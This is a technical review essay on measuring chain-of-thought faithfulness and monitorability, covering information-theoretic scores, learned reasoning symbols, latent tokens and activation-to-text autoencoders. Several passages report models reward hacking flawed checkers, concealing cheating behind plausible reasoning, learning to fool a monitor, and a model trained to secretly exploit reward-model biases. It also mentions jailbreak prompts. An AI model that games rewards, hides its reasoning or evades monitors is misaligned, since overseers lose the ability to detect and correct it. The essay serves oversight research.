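For a single chain, Liu and colleagues estimate both terms by showing the model three versions of the context and comparing its predictions for each token of the step:

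D₁ = Σ KL[p(token | q, all earlier steps) ‖ p(token | q, supporting steps)],

D₂ = Σ KL[p(token | q, supporting steps) ‖ p(token | q)].

Every version also includes the part of the step that the model has already written. The unfaithfulness score for one step is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). The score for the whole chain uses the same formula, with D₁ and D₂ each summed over all the steps and the answer. If D₁ is 0.2 and D₂ is 1.8, the score is 10%.

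The question appears in all three versions, so this method doesn't measure the direct path from question to answer. If a model ignores its chain, its prediction of the answer is the same in every version, both terms are zero, and the score for the answer is undefined. When the terms are close to zero, tiny differences determine the score. The method is useful for finding hidden links inside a chain, but it needs a separate check that the chain affects the answer.

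In the controlled tests, Liu and colleagues gave a model private information and told it not to mention it. One message contained the model's own earlier answer and said an expert considered it correct. Another contained an outline of its earlier reasoning. The first message should create hidden dependence mainly at the answer, and the second throughout the chain of reasoning. The table gives unfaithfulness scores in percent for Qwen3-30B.

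| Task and part of the response | No message | Private answer | Private outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, final answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH, whole chain | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2, final answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2, whole chain | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, final answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, whole chain | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

(MATH and Omni-MATH-2 are sets of maths problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA asks questions that combine several facts.)

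The pattern matches the prediction. When the message instead called the earlier answer *incorrect* and the model changed its answer, both scores rose. But the outline has only a small effect on the two maths tasks, and the 0.8-point rise on Omni-MATH-2 is not much larger than its standard error. The score is a ratio, so it can also rise because the supported part shrinks. A model that already has the answer in its prompt may get less information from its own steps.

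Scores also depend on which model identifies the supporting steps. GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash identified mostly the same links as DeepSeek, with pairwise F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95, but the average score for whole chains on MATH ranged from 19.2% to 20.9% across the three models. That range is wider than the effect of the private outline on the same task, so comparisons are safer when the same model identifies the steps throughout. The main conclusions held when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek.

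### Uncertainty and correctness

Answers with higher unfaithfulness scores tended to be less certain. For Qwen3-30B, the rank correlation between an answer's score and its entropy was between 0.60 and 0.80 on the three tasks, and between 0.80 and 0.88 for D₁ alone. For whole chains, the correlation between unfaithfulness and the answer's entropy was close to zero. The correlation between an individual step's unfaithfulness and its own entropy was weaker for steps further from the answer, and sometimes became negative.

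Liu and colleagues correctly describe this as a consistent association, but part of it may come from how D₁ is calculated. D₁ is a KL divergence, so it has to be small when a model is nearly certain of the same answer with and without the extra steps, because the two distributions are almost identical. Less certain predictions leave more room for a difference. KL-DE has a similar problem. The correlation therefore doesn't show that hidden dependence makes models uncertain, or the reverse.

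Neither the answer's score nor the whole chain's score was consistently related to correctness, so accuracy can't replace measuring faithfulness. Wrong answers had slightly lower answer scores than right ones on MATH, but higher scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On all three tasks, Qwen3-30B's wrong answers depended more on their supporting steps than its right answers did, but this effect was weaker in other models and nearly absent in some cases.

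The framework also separates steps that lead to the answer from steps that don't, and calls dependence in the second group inefficient. Telling Qwen3-30B to avoid redundant reasoning cut its inefficiency on MATH from 35.6% to 17.7%.

Training against unfaithfulness worked less well. The method fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses and rewards it for making each step predictable from the supporting steps alone. On MATH, ordinary fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%, and the new method raised it to 19.7%. Removing the useless steps as well lowered it to 18.3%, still above the starting point. Accuracy didn't fall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in faithfulness is modest.

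### Rewarding chains that tell a monitor something

Another approach leaves the update alone and changes the reward. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors, language models that read a chain of thought and judge whether the output has some property Y, such as cheating on a test. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the chain in addition to the prompt. They prove that

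0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;C|P)).

If the chain adds 0.02 units of information about cheating, measured with natural logarithms, reading it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. When the property depends only on the prompt and the answer, what the chain reveals about the whole answer splits into

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P).

A chain that adds no information about the answer beyond the prompt is therefore useless to an ideal monitor, and one that does add information may still not help, because all of it could be in the second term. For example, the chain might reveal the program's variable names but nothing about whether the program cheats.

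Anwar and colleagues add that I(A;C|P) must be positive whenever a task requires the chain. But it is zero for the toy model that takes the bit F from its rationale, because it can reveal dependence only if the chain varies between runs on the same prompt. They also note that it can be positive for a chain that explains an answer after the fact or quotes it.

A practical monitor falls short of the ideal for two reasons. It may misread what the chain implies about the output, which they call the information gap, or misjudge whether an output counts as cheating, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to matter more for current models, which have limited ability to hide messages in text.

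To use I(A;C|P) as a reward, they have the model write 16 responses to each prompt p. For a response with chain cᵢ and answer aᵢ, the estimate is

Îᵢ = log π(aᵢ | cᵢ, p) − log[(1/16) Σₖ π(aᵢ | cₖ, p)].

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average over all 16 chains, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.39. If every chain makes the answer equally likely, the estimate is zero. This is better than a correlation because it pairs each answer with other chains while keeping the prompt the same, so a model that ignores its chain can't score above zero.

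They tested the reward on three tasks with a built-in way to cheat. In a Python task, the model could hardcode the answers to two visible tests. In a maths task, the checker accepted any negative number. In the third, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language, but the task's own reward depended only on syntax, so a trivial statement would pass.

On the maths and Lean tasks, models trained only on the task reward learned to write sensible-looking reasoning and then give an answer that exploited the flaw, even though they were not penalised for revealing it. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made this concealment worse on all three tasks. On the Python task, the model cheated less for about 400 steps, then learned to fool the monitor and resumed cheating.

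Adding the information reward to the other two kept the monitor accurate on the Python and maths tasks but helped less on Lean. Cheating disappeared on the Python task, never developed on the maths task, and became less common on Lean. This is a better result than in Jia and colleagues' code repair experiment, where the lookup tables remained. The monitor probably explains the difference. If the chain has to reflect the answer and the monitor penalises chains that reveal cheating, solving the problem honestly is the easiest way to satisfy both requirements.

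A language model also scored the final chains from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they lay out the reasoning behind the answer.

| Training reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so the chains that concealed cheating were as easy to read as the others. Coverage isn't a reliable guide to honesty either. On the maths task, coverage rose sharply when the monitor's reward was added, even though the monitor became less accurate.

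*AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) also rewards chains that matter for the answer, but it learns an attention mask over the chain to find the tokens that are crucial for producing a correct answer. The reward encourages the model to write chains with such tokens.

A model could increase its information reward by writing its answer into the chain. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their three main tasks, so they tried to provoke it by training GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with prompts that described the grading. With an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of chains stated the answer at least twice. That share was 55.1% with a prompt explaining that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. The estimated information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064, and a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of responses.

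They conclude that current models don't seem to exploit the reward, and they give a good reason why repeating the answer often fails. If all 16 chains lead to the same answer, stating it again earns no reward. But when the answers differ between runs, a chain that only states its own answer would score very well.

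## Short sequences of learned discrete tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) introduces Abstract Chain-of-Thought, a method that adds 64 new symbols to a language model's vocabulary and trains the model to write a short string of them instead of a chain of thought. The paper illustrates this with a problem that asks for the distance from A to B. A car drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, and the whole trip takes four hours. An ordinary chain of thought sets up an equation for the distance and solves it in eight steps. With the new method, the model writes "C A E F A BB D G BA H AC B AD F" and then answers 120 km.

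Short sequences of learned discrete tokens were mainly meant to save computation. They also look promising as a test of whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, because one can calculate exactly how much information a short string from a small vocabulary can carry.

### Teaching a model new symbols

A new symbol is useless to a model at first, because the vector that represents it inside the network starts out random. Training therefore begins with three warm-up rounds, each in two parts, on problems that come with written reasoning and a correct answer.

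In the part that Ramji and colleagues call bottlenecked, the model processes the prompt, the written reasoning, a string of symbols and the answer, in that order. The symbols can attend to the prompt and the written reasoning. An attention mask lets the answer attend to the prompt and the symbols but not the written reasoning. In the first round, the researchers pick the symbols at random. A reasoning step of 20 tokens, for example, gets between one and ten symbols. In later rounds, the model writes the string itself after reading the prompt and the written reasoning.

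The other part is self-distillation, which leaves out the written reasoning. The model writes a string from the prompt alone, and training makes that string and the correct answer more likely.

The reinforcement learning after the warm-up uses GRPO, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues. While the model writes its string, the software blocks every token except the 64 symbols and an end marker, and forces the end marker after 128 symbols. The model then responds in ordinary language, and another language model scores the response from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. None of the scoring criteria concern the string, so the model has no incentive to use the symbols in a way that anyone else could follow.

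### What the mask blocks

Let X be the prompt, Z the string of symbols, H the hidden states at the symbols' positions and Y the answer. C now stands for the written reasoning. Ramji and colleagues apply the data processing inequality to the bottlenecked part of the warm-up and get

I(C;Y|X,Z) ≤ I(C;H|X,Z).

Both sides are conditional on Z, so they measure information beyond what the choice of symbols conveys. If the symbols were the only channel, anyone could recompute H from the prompt and the string, and both sides would be zero. The right-hand side can be positive only because the network computed H while attending to the written reasoning. The bound therefore describes a state channel, not a token channel. (It also leaves out the states at the two markers that open and close the string, although the mask lets these attend to the written reasoning too.)

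In the first round, the symbols are random, so only the string's length can reflect the written reasoning. Any other information from the reasoning can reach the answer only through the state vectors at the symbols' positions.

The symbols themselves have a capacity of

128 × log₂ 64 = 768 bits.

Each hidden vector in Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the 128 vectors from a single layer take up about 8.4 million bits, or 11,000 times the symbols' capacity of 768 bits. The network can't use all that space reliably, but it would need only a tiny fraction of it to carry more information than the symbols can.

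The finished model answers a new question without written reasoning, so there is none to block, and the prompt and string fully determine the states. The answer can still attend directly to the prompt. The design therefore places a bottleneck between written reasoning and answer during part of training, but never between question and answer.

Running the model afresh on the string alone, as in Markovian training, would close the direct path. The string would still have room for either degenerate message, a copy of the question or the answer itself. By Scarlett's estimate for English, 768 bits can hold about 570 characters, enough for many maths questions, and a four-digit answer would fit more than 50 times over. A reader can at least see "108 more pounds" in an English chain, but can't tell whether "C A E F A" is a copied question, a verdict or a calculation.

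### Accuracy and length

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (competition maths), AlpacaEval (everyday instructions, scored by how often a judge prefers the response to a reference) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts). The token counts are averages per question.

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Tokens | HotpotQA F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
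| Original model | 82.4 | 1,205 | 52.4 | 322 | 51.1 | 527 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 46.7 | 212 | 49.0 | 173 |
| Fine-tuned without reasoning | 85.8 | 394 | 54.9 | 298 | 51.3 | 331 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuned and RL | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.4 | 496 | 58.1 | 735 |
| Symbols, RL only | 82.0 | 118 | 50.4 | 229 | 49.0 | 149 |
| Symbols, warm-up only | 88.0 | 173 | 55.9 | 251 | 53.7 | 174 |
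| Symbols, warm-up and RL | 90.8 | 144 | 60.8 | 225 | 58.8 | 171 |

With the full training, symbols did about as well as written reasoning. The 1.8-point gap on MATH-500 is nine problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Three other models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results.

Ramji and colleagues report up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. That figure (1,671 divided by 144) compares total length, because both counts include the response as well as the reasoning. The reduction was 4.3 times on HotpotQA and 2.2 times on AlpacaEval.

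Some of the reasoning may also have moved into the response. When asked about a triangle with sides of 13, 14 and 15, the model writes its string and then explains in English that half the perimeter is 21, the area is 84 and the height is therefore 12. On the harder problems of AIME 2025, a school maths competition, it generated 3,438 tokens on average. At most 128 of those tokens can be symbols, so at least 96% of the output was ordinary text after the string. The answers to these problems may depend much more on that text than on the symbols.

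In other responses, the model does all the computation in the symbols and the states. Asked how many five-digit multiples of 5 have digits that add up to 20, it wrote a string of symbols and then the correct answer, 1,116, without any working in words. The written chain for the same question has two cases, with 597 and 519 solutions. Nobody can tell from the string whether the symbol-trained model counted the two cases separately.

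### Shuffling and cutting the string

Ramji and colleagues did intervene on the string. In one test they put the symbols in a random order before the model responded, and in another they cut the string off after 32 symbols. The table gives the scores of the fully trained Qwen3-8B. (Scores for intact strings differ slightly between the two experiments.)

| Task | Intact | Shuffled | Intact | Cut to 32 symbols |
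|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 90.8 | 84.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 60.3 | 54.3 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| HotpotQA | 57.9 | 49.2 | 58.6 | 52.4 |

Shuffling the symbols is the more informative test because it leaves the length of the string, and therefore the amount of computation, unchanged. Shuffling lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 7.8 points, so the order of the symbols must have mattered for at least 7.8% of the answers. Before reinforcement learning the drop was 4.2 points, which suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to order.

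These results show that the answer depends on the string, but not how much. A shuffled string is unlike anything the model produced in training, and may itself cause errors. With shuffled strings, the model scored lower on MATH-500 than the 85.8% of a model fine-tuned without any reasoning. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that part of the drop may come from such errors.

The test could also underestimate dependence, because shuffling preserves how often each symbol occurs. There are about 2¹⁷⁰ possible sets of frequencies for 64 symbols in 128 places, so the frequencies alone could carry about 170 of the 768 bits, more than enough to encode most answers.

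Ramji and colleagues also trained versions with vocabularies of 1 to 512 symbols. With one symbol, strings can differ only in length, so they can carry about 7 bits. Performance generally improved as the vocabulary grew, then levelled off or fell slightly, and 64 symbols worked best overall. The maximum length was the same throughout, so the benefit of a larger vocabulary suggests that the choice of symbols matters and that the string does more than give the network time to compute.

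They didn't test strings taken from other questions. Suppose the model sees the question about the car along with a string it wrote for a similar trip of 90 km. If it answers 90, the string carries the distance or something that determines it. An answer of 120 would be ambiguous, as with any edit made while the model can see the question. Because the model wrote the borrowed string itself, the string is less likely to confuse it just by looking strange.

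Two other missing tests would be just as easy to run. Closing the string immediately after it opens would show whether the model needs any symbols, and filling the string with copies of one symbol would show how much of the benefit comes from the extra positions alone.

### Removing latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, ran the removal test on two related methods, Coconut and CODI. These models reason in latent tokens, which are continuous vectors rather than symbols. At each step, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a token, though CODI first applies a small extra transformation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B to use six latent tokens per question, then stopped the reasoning after zero to five of them.

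On two logic tasks, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach the same answers they gave with all six. This undermines earlier claims that Coconut solves these tasks by using its latent tokens to search many paths at once. If the model does search, it can finish while reading the question. On the same tasks, models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning to settle on an answer. On GSM8k-Aug maths problems, every model needed at least some of its latent tokens.

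In earlier comparisons, models with latent tokens beat models that answered directly, but only the models with latent tokens had learned from worked solutions. To remove this difference, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in three modes: directly, after latent tokens, and after written reasoning. On the logic tasks, the accuracy of direct answers was within 0.4 points of the accuracy with latent tokens. On the maths problems, direct answers ranged from 5.9 points less accurate to 2.4 points more accurate, depending on the method and base model. So a model can learn to need latent tokens even though the same training would have let it do nearly as well without them.

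The same doubt applies to Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The model that used symbols scored 5 points higher on MATH-500 than a model fine-tuned without reasoning, but its training also included written reasoning during warm-up, followed by reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate what the symbols contribute when the model answers. A fairer test would train one model to answer both with and without its symbols and compare the two scores.

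### Calculations inside latent tokens

Where latent tokens did matter, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. For each vector, they found the ten words or numbers in the model's vocabulary that it most resembled, then searched these for the steps of a known solution. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The numbers 30 and 40 appeared in separate latent tokens, followed by the total of 70.

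When the models answered correctly, this search found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases, counting numbers from the question as available inputs. It found solutions taken from other problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the high rate was not just an artifact of the search. When the models answered incorrectly, it still found the correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

When a latent token seemed to hold 10 × 3 = 30, they also changed one of the inputs in the question and checked whether the number in the token changed to match. For one Coconut model, each step of the solution passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of correct answers, and all three in 67%.

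This is good evidence that the latent tokens track the calculation, but the edits were to the question, not the latent tokens, so the toy model that ignores its rationale would pass the same check. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge they haven't shown that the models use the solutions they found. Changing the latent token from 30 to 40 while leaving the question unchanged would be a direct test. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that analyses of other latent reasoning systems have found that continuous latent tokens are often too similar to one another and have little effect on the answer.

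### A codebook of continuous thinking tokens

Discrete symbols are easier to work with in such experiments, because one can copy or replace them exactly. A codebook, meaning a fixed list of learned entries, doesn't guarantee this advantage. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, use a codebook of 512 vectors that are supposed to store general strategies for solving problems. But instead of picking an entry, their method blends all of them into each "thinking token":

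tₖ = Σ aₖⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is the vector from entry j and the weights aₖⱼ add up to 1. A token might be 60% entry 12 and 40% entry 300, or 61% and 39%. There is no finite list of possible tokens to count, so the capacity formula for symbols doesn't apply. The method inserts 48 of these vectors for maths, or 16 for programming, into a late layer of Qwen3-4B, and the question remains in view.

The vectors may not depend on the question at all. In the published formula, the weights come from the codebook and a set of learned queries that all questions share. If that is the whole calculation, the vectors are the same for every question and carry no information about it. But Zheng and colleagues report that algebra problems and derivative problems activate different parts of the codebook, which would require the weights to vary with the question.

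In the ablation, removing the codebook lowered accuracy more than removing any other component, so the trained system depends on it. But this result is inconclusive, because a fixed set of vectors could have the same effect by acting as a general instruction, such as "work carefully." The vectors also didn't replace written work. On AIME problems, the model produced an average of 7,690 tokens, compared with 6,490 for the original model. Its accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for the original, a difference of three questions out of 60.

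### Why the symbols have no readable meaning

Abstract Chain-of-Thought passes on discrete symbols, so an investigator can record a string, count the possible alternatives and insert exactly the same string into another run, but these steps don't show what a symbol means.

Each symbol's role comes entirely from what the network learned to do with it. If someone swaps the vectors of symbols F and G, along with the weights that the model uses to predict them, the model writes G wherever it would have written F, and every answer stays the same. The same is true of all 64! (about 10⁸⁹) ways of renaming the symbols, so nothing about the name F ties it to subtraction or a speed. A plus sign in a Python program, by contrast, has a fixed meaning. English words also come with meanings that the model learned from human text, although training can change how it uses them.

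In Anwar and colleagues' terms, an outside reader who has never seen the symbols gains nothing from them at first, so all the benefit the trained model gets from them would count as a gap between the model and the reader.

After reinforcement learning, Ramji and colleagues' model used one symbol, F, far more than the rest, and the symbol frequencies roughly followed a power law, as word frequencies do in natural languages. They take this to mean that the model has learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. That is possible, but the frequencies are weak evidence for it. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone also used one symbol more than any other, although its distribution looked less like a power law, and it was slightly less accurate than the original model. Uneven use also reduces the information in a string. If one symbol filled half the positions and the other 63 shared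 the rest equally, each position would carry at most about 4 bits instead of 6.

Researchers could try to work out what each symbol means by experiment, for example by replacing F with G in thousands of strings and recording how the model's responses change. But a symbol's effect may depend on its neighbours and on the question, so F may have no single meaning.

### Reading codes with a trained decoder

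In Discrete Latent Reasoning, Chang and colleagues try to connect their symbols to text from the beginning. They first turn written reasoning into an image of the text. An encoder built for reading documents compresses the image into a few vectors, and each vector is replaced by the nearest of 10,000 entries in a codebook. A decoder learns to recover the original text from these codes. A language model then learns to read a question, write the codes, and then give its answer.

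The code sequences are much shorter than written reasoning. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model used 6.5 codes per problem, compared with 127 tokens of written reasoning. It answered 63.3% of the problems correctly, while the version trained on written reasoning got 81.2% and the version trained to answer directly got 26.2%. On MATH-500, an 8-billion-parameter model got 54.0% with about 30 codes, compared with 69.4% with written reasoning and 33.5% without any.

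A code from a list of 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits. Scarlett estimates that 127 tokens of English contain roughly 680 bits. The decoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to fill in much of the text from what it learned in training. In one example it replaces the name Eliza with "Ethan", and in another it turns 45 slices of pizza into "45 people at the party".

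Chang and colleagues regard such errors as superficial, because the arithmetic is usually right in the examples they show. One example is harder to dismiss. The problem is how many years a lemon tree takes to start earning money if it costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and yields 2,256,855 lemons a year that sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers 1, but the decoder's text multiplies 90 by $1.50 to get $135 and then multiplies that by 12. It never mentions the number of lemons or compares income with cost. The codes may have contained the right reasoning, which the decoder translated incorrectly. They may equally have contained nothing useful, in which case the model answered from the question, which was still in its context.

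The decoder can't distinguish these cases, because it was trained only to reproduce the text that goes with a string of codes. Its training sends no signal back to the language model, which keeps it from disturbing the model's reasoning. But this also means that fluent decoded text is no evidence that the model uses the codes as the text suggests. If the decoder recovers the right steps, the codes contain usable information about those steps.

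Reinforcement learning adds a weak link between the two. A frozen copy of the language model reads the question and the decoded text, and the model in training earns an extra reward if this copy answers correctly. This favours codes whose decoded text is helpful, and it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%. But the copy can sometimes answer from the question alone, so even useless text can earn the reward. The decoder is also frozen at this stage, so if the model began to use a code in a new way, the decoder would still translate it the old way.

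Cutting the codes short gives better evidence that the answers need them. When Chang and colleagues forced the 4-billion-parameter model to stop after four codes, its average accuracy on four sets of maths problems fell from 63.2% to 50.8%. Some answers therefore depended on later codes or on the computation at their positions, though the unfamiliar early stop may have caused part of the drop.

Exchanging codes would also test the decoder's readings. In one problem, Tom has 5 books, sells 4 and buys 38 more, and the decoder reads the codes as 5 − 4 = 1 and 1 + 38 = 39. An investigator could replace them with codes that the decoder reads as 5 − 3 = 2 and 2 + 38 = 40, without changing the question. If the model then answered 40, and its answers matched the replacement codes in the same way across many problems, the readings would describe something that the answers depend on.

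## Text and concept bottlenecks on a model's activations

A language model's activations, or hidden states, are as unreadable as a string of learned symbols. Two recent systems summarise activations in words or concepts and give a second network only that summary to work from. The second network therefore depends on the summary, but the studied model's answer does not, because the model still computes it from the original activations.

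### Turning an activation into text and back

One of these systems is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built at Anthropic from two modified copies of the studied model. The verbaliser receives a single activation h in place of a word and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared error

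L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when the reconstruction error is smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

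Readability comes instead from how the verbaliser and reconstructor are first trained. When both started as plain copies of the model, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A KL penalty helps keep the text readable during joint training. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

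The text is a true token channel and is under 500 tokens long. The training contexts are longer, so the verbaliser can't copy a whole context into the text. But with a vocabulary the size of Llama's, 500 tokens could still carry about 8,500 bits.

### What the explanations reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the text grows more informative during training. They chose five settings in which they knew something the activation should contain, and checked whether the text revealed it. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. On one classification test, for example, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%.

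They acknowledge that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all five tests. So the scores can be used to compare versions of an NLA, but they don't show that the activation is needed to do well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found this problem in tests of earlier methods. On some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could get from the input.

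The main practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Invented documents, including a fake Oxford study, had taught this target that the reward models used in training have 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to satisfy 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the target was knowingly exploiting these preferences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

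This is a real improvement, although the agent still failed in about six cases out of seven. It is less clear where the useful text came from, because the NLA started as a copy of the target and its weights already contained knowledge of the fake study. A verbaliser given activations with signs of a chocolate recipe might add "known reward model biases" from its own memory. Memory alone does not easily explain why NLAs trained at a later layer named specific biases but not the reward model. Giving the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct check.

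### Predictive concept decoders

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use a list of concepts as the channel. Their encoder is a single linear layer that scores 32,768 concepts for each token and keeps the 16 with the highest scores:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

Here a is an activation from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. W_enc and b produce the scores, TopK sets all but the highest 16 to zero, and W_emb turns the result into a vector that the decoder can take as input. The decoder is another copy of Llama with a small trainable adapter. It receives these vectors and a question about the model, such as whether the model assumes the user is a woman.

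The decoder never sees the raw activations, and the encoder never sees the question. Hiding the question from the encoder addresses a weakness of many earlier designs, in which the encoder could send just the answer.

The first stage of training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three 16-token parts. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder compresses its activations at the middle part, and the decoder predicts the third part one token at a time. They then freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about a user, covering 78 attributes. They hold out two more attributes, gender and age, for testing.

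An automated system writes a description of each concept only after training, based on the passages in which the concept is most active. In one example with a male user, the descriptions of the relevant concepts mention the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder may treat such a concept as a general sign that the user is male, even though the description refers only to a name.

The channel can also carry more information than "16 concepts" suggests. Choosing 16 concepts from 32,768 can convey about 196 bits per token, and the encoder passes on the strength of each concept as well. At 16 bits each, the strengths can carry up to another 256 bits, so they could leak information much as the soft scores in a concept bottleneck model do.

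### Scaling and comparison with baselines

The encoder's concepts became easier to describe and covered more user attributes as training data increased, but both trends began to level off beyond 100 million tokens. With fewer than 36 million tokens, its concepts scored higher on interpretability than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text. With more data, the concepts of sparse autoencoders that kept 50 per token scored higher than the encoder's.

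The most useful baseline for the decoder is LatentQA, which has the same design but reads the activations without a bottleneck. From 36 million tokens onward, the concept decoder was about as accurate as LatentQA on the two held-out attributes, so the bottleneck reduced accuracy little on this task.

Results on harder tasks were mixed. Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak prompt that get Llama to give dangerous instructions, and asked the decoder what the model was thinking about. When the prompt was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful request 50% of the time, compared with under 30% for LatentQA and for asking Llama directly. With another disguise, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the identification rate, so the 16 concepts must have left out a lot of information the decoder could use.

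In another test, Llama received the answer to a question about a large prime number as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it got the answer, it usually invented a clever method. The concept decoder revealed the shortcut more often than Llama did, but the version without the bottleneck again did best, followed closely by LatentQA. Because the decoders read activations from the message that contained the shortcut, their answers may show that Llama had read about a shortcut, not that it used one. Huang and colleagues checked separately that Llama used the shortcut, by confirming that it could answer correctly only when given it.

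### Which network depends on the channel

In both systems, the activation is a common cause of the studied model's answer and of the text or concept list. It affects the answer separately, through the model's remaining layers. Editing the text changes the rebuilt activation, and editing the concept list can change the decoder's answer, but the studied model has no access to the text or the list. It is like the toy model that computes its answer from the prompt without using the accurate rationale that accompanies it.

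To close this gap, an experimenter would have to put the channel's content back into the studied model, which for an NLA means replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the text. If the model still gave its usual answer, the text would be sufficient to produce that answer, and editing one claim in the text should then change the answer accordingly. A full bottleneck would require replacing the activation at every position in that layer, because later layers can also read the activations at other positions. At an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the model might not work well enough for the test to be informative.

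Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, use an earlier study of Claude Haiku 3.5 as their standard for explanation. Researchers in that study asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for "Texas" became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted the explanation because its result depended on the model's output, which a natural language autoencoder's reconstruction score does not involve.

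### Steering with edited text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go part of the way. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's text suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt activations from both versions, and took the difference Δ. They then added it to the original activation:

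h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength the rabbit disappeared, and about half the completions ended cleanly in "mouse" or "house".

This changes the studied model's answer, but it leaves the original activation in place, including any information the text left out. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text is closer to a bottleneck. That replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

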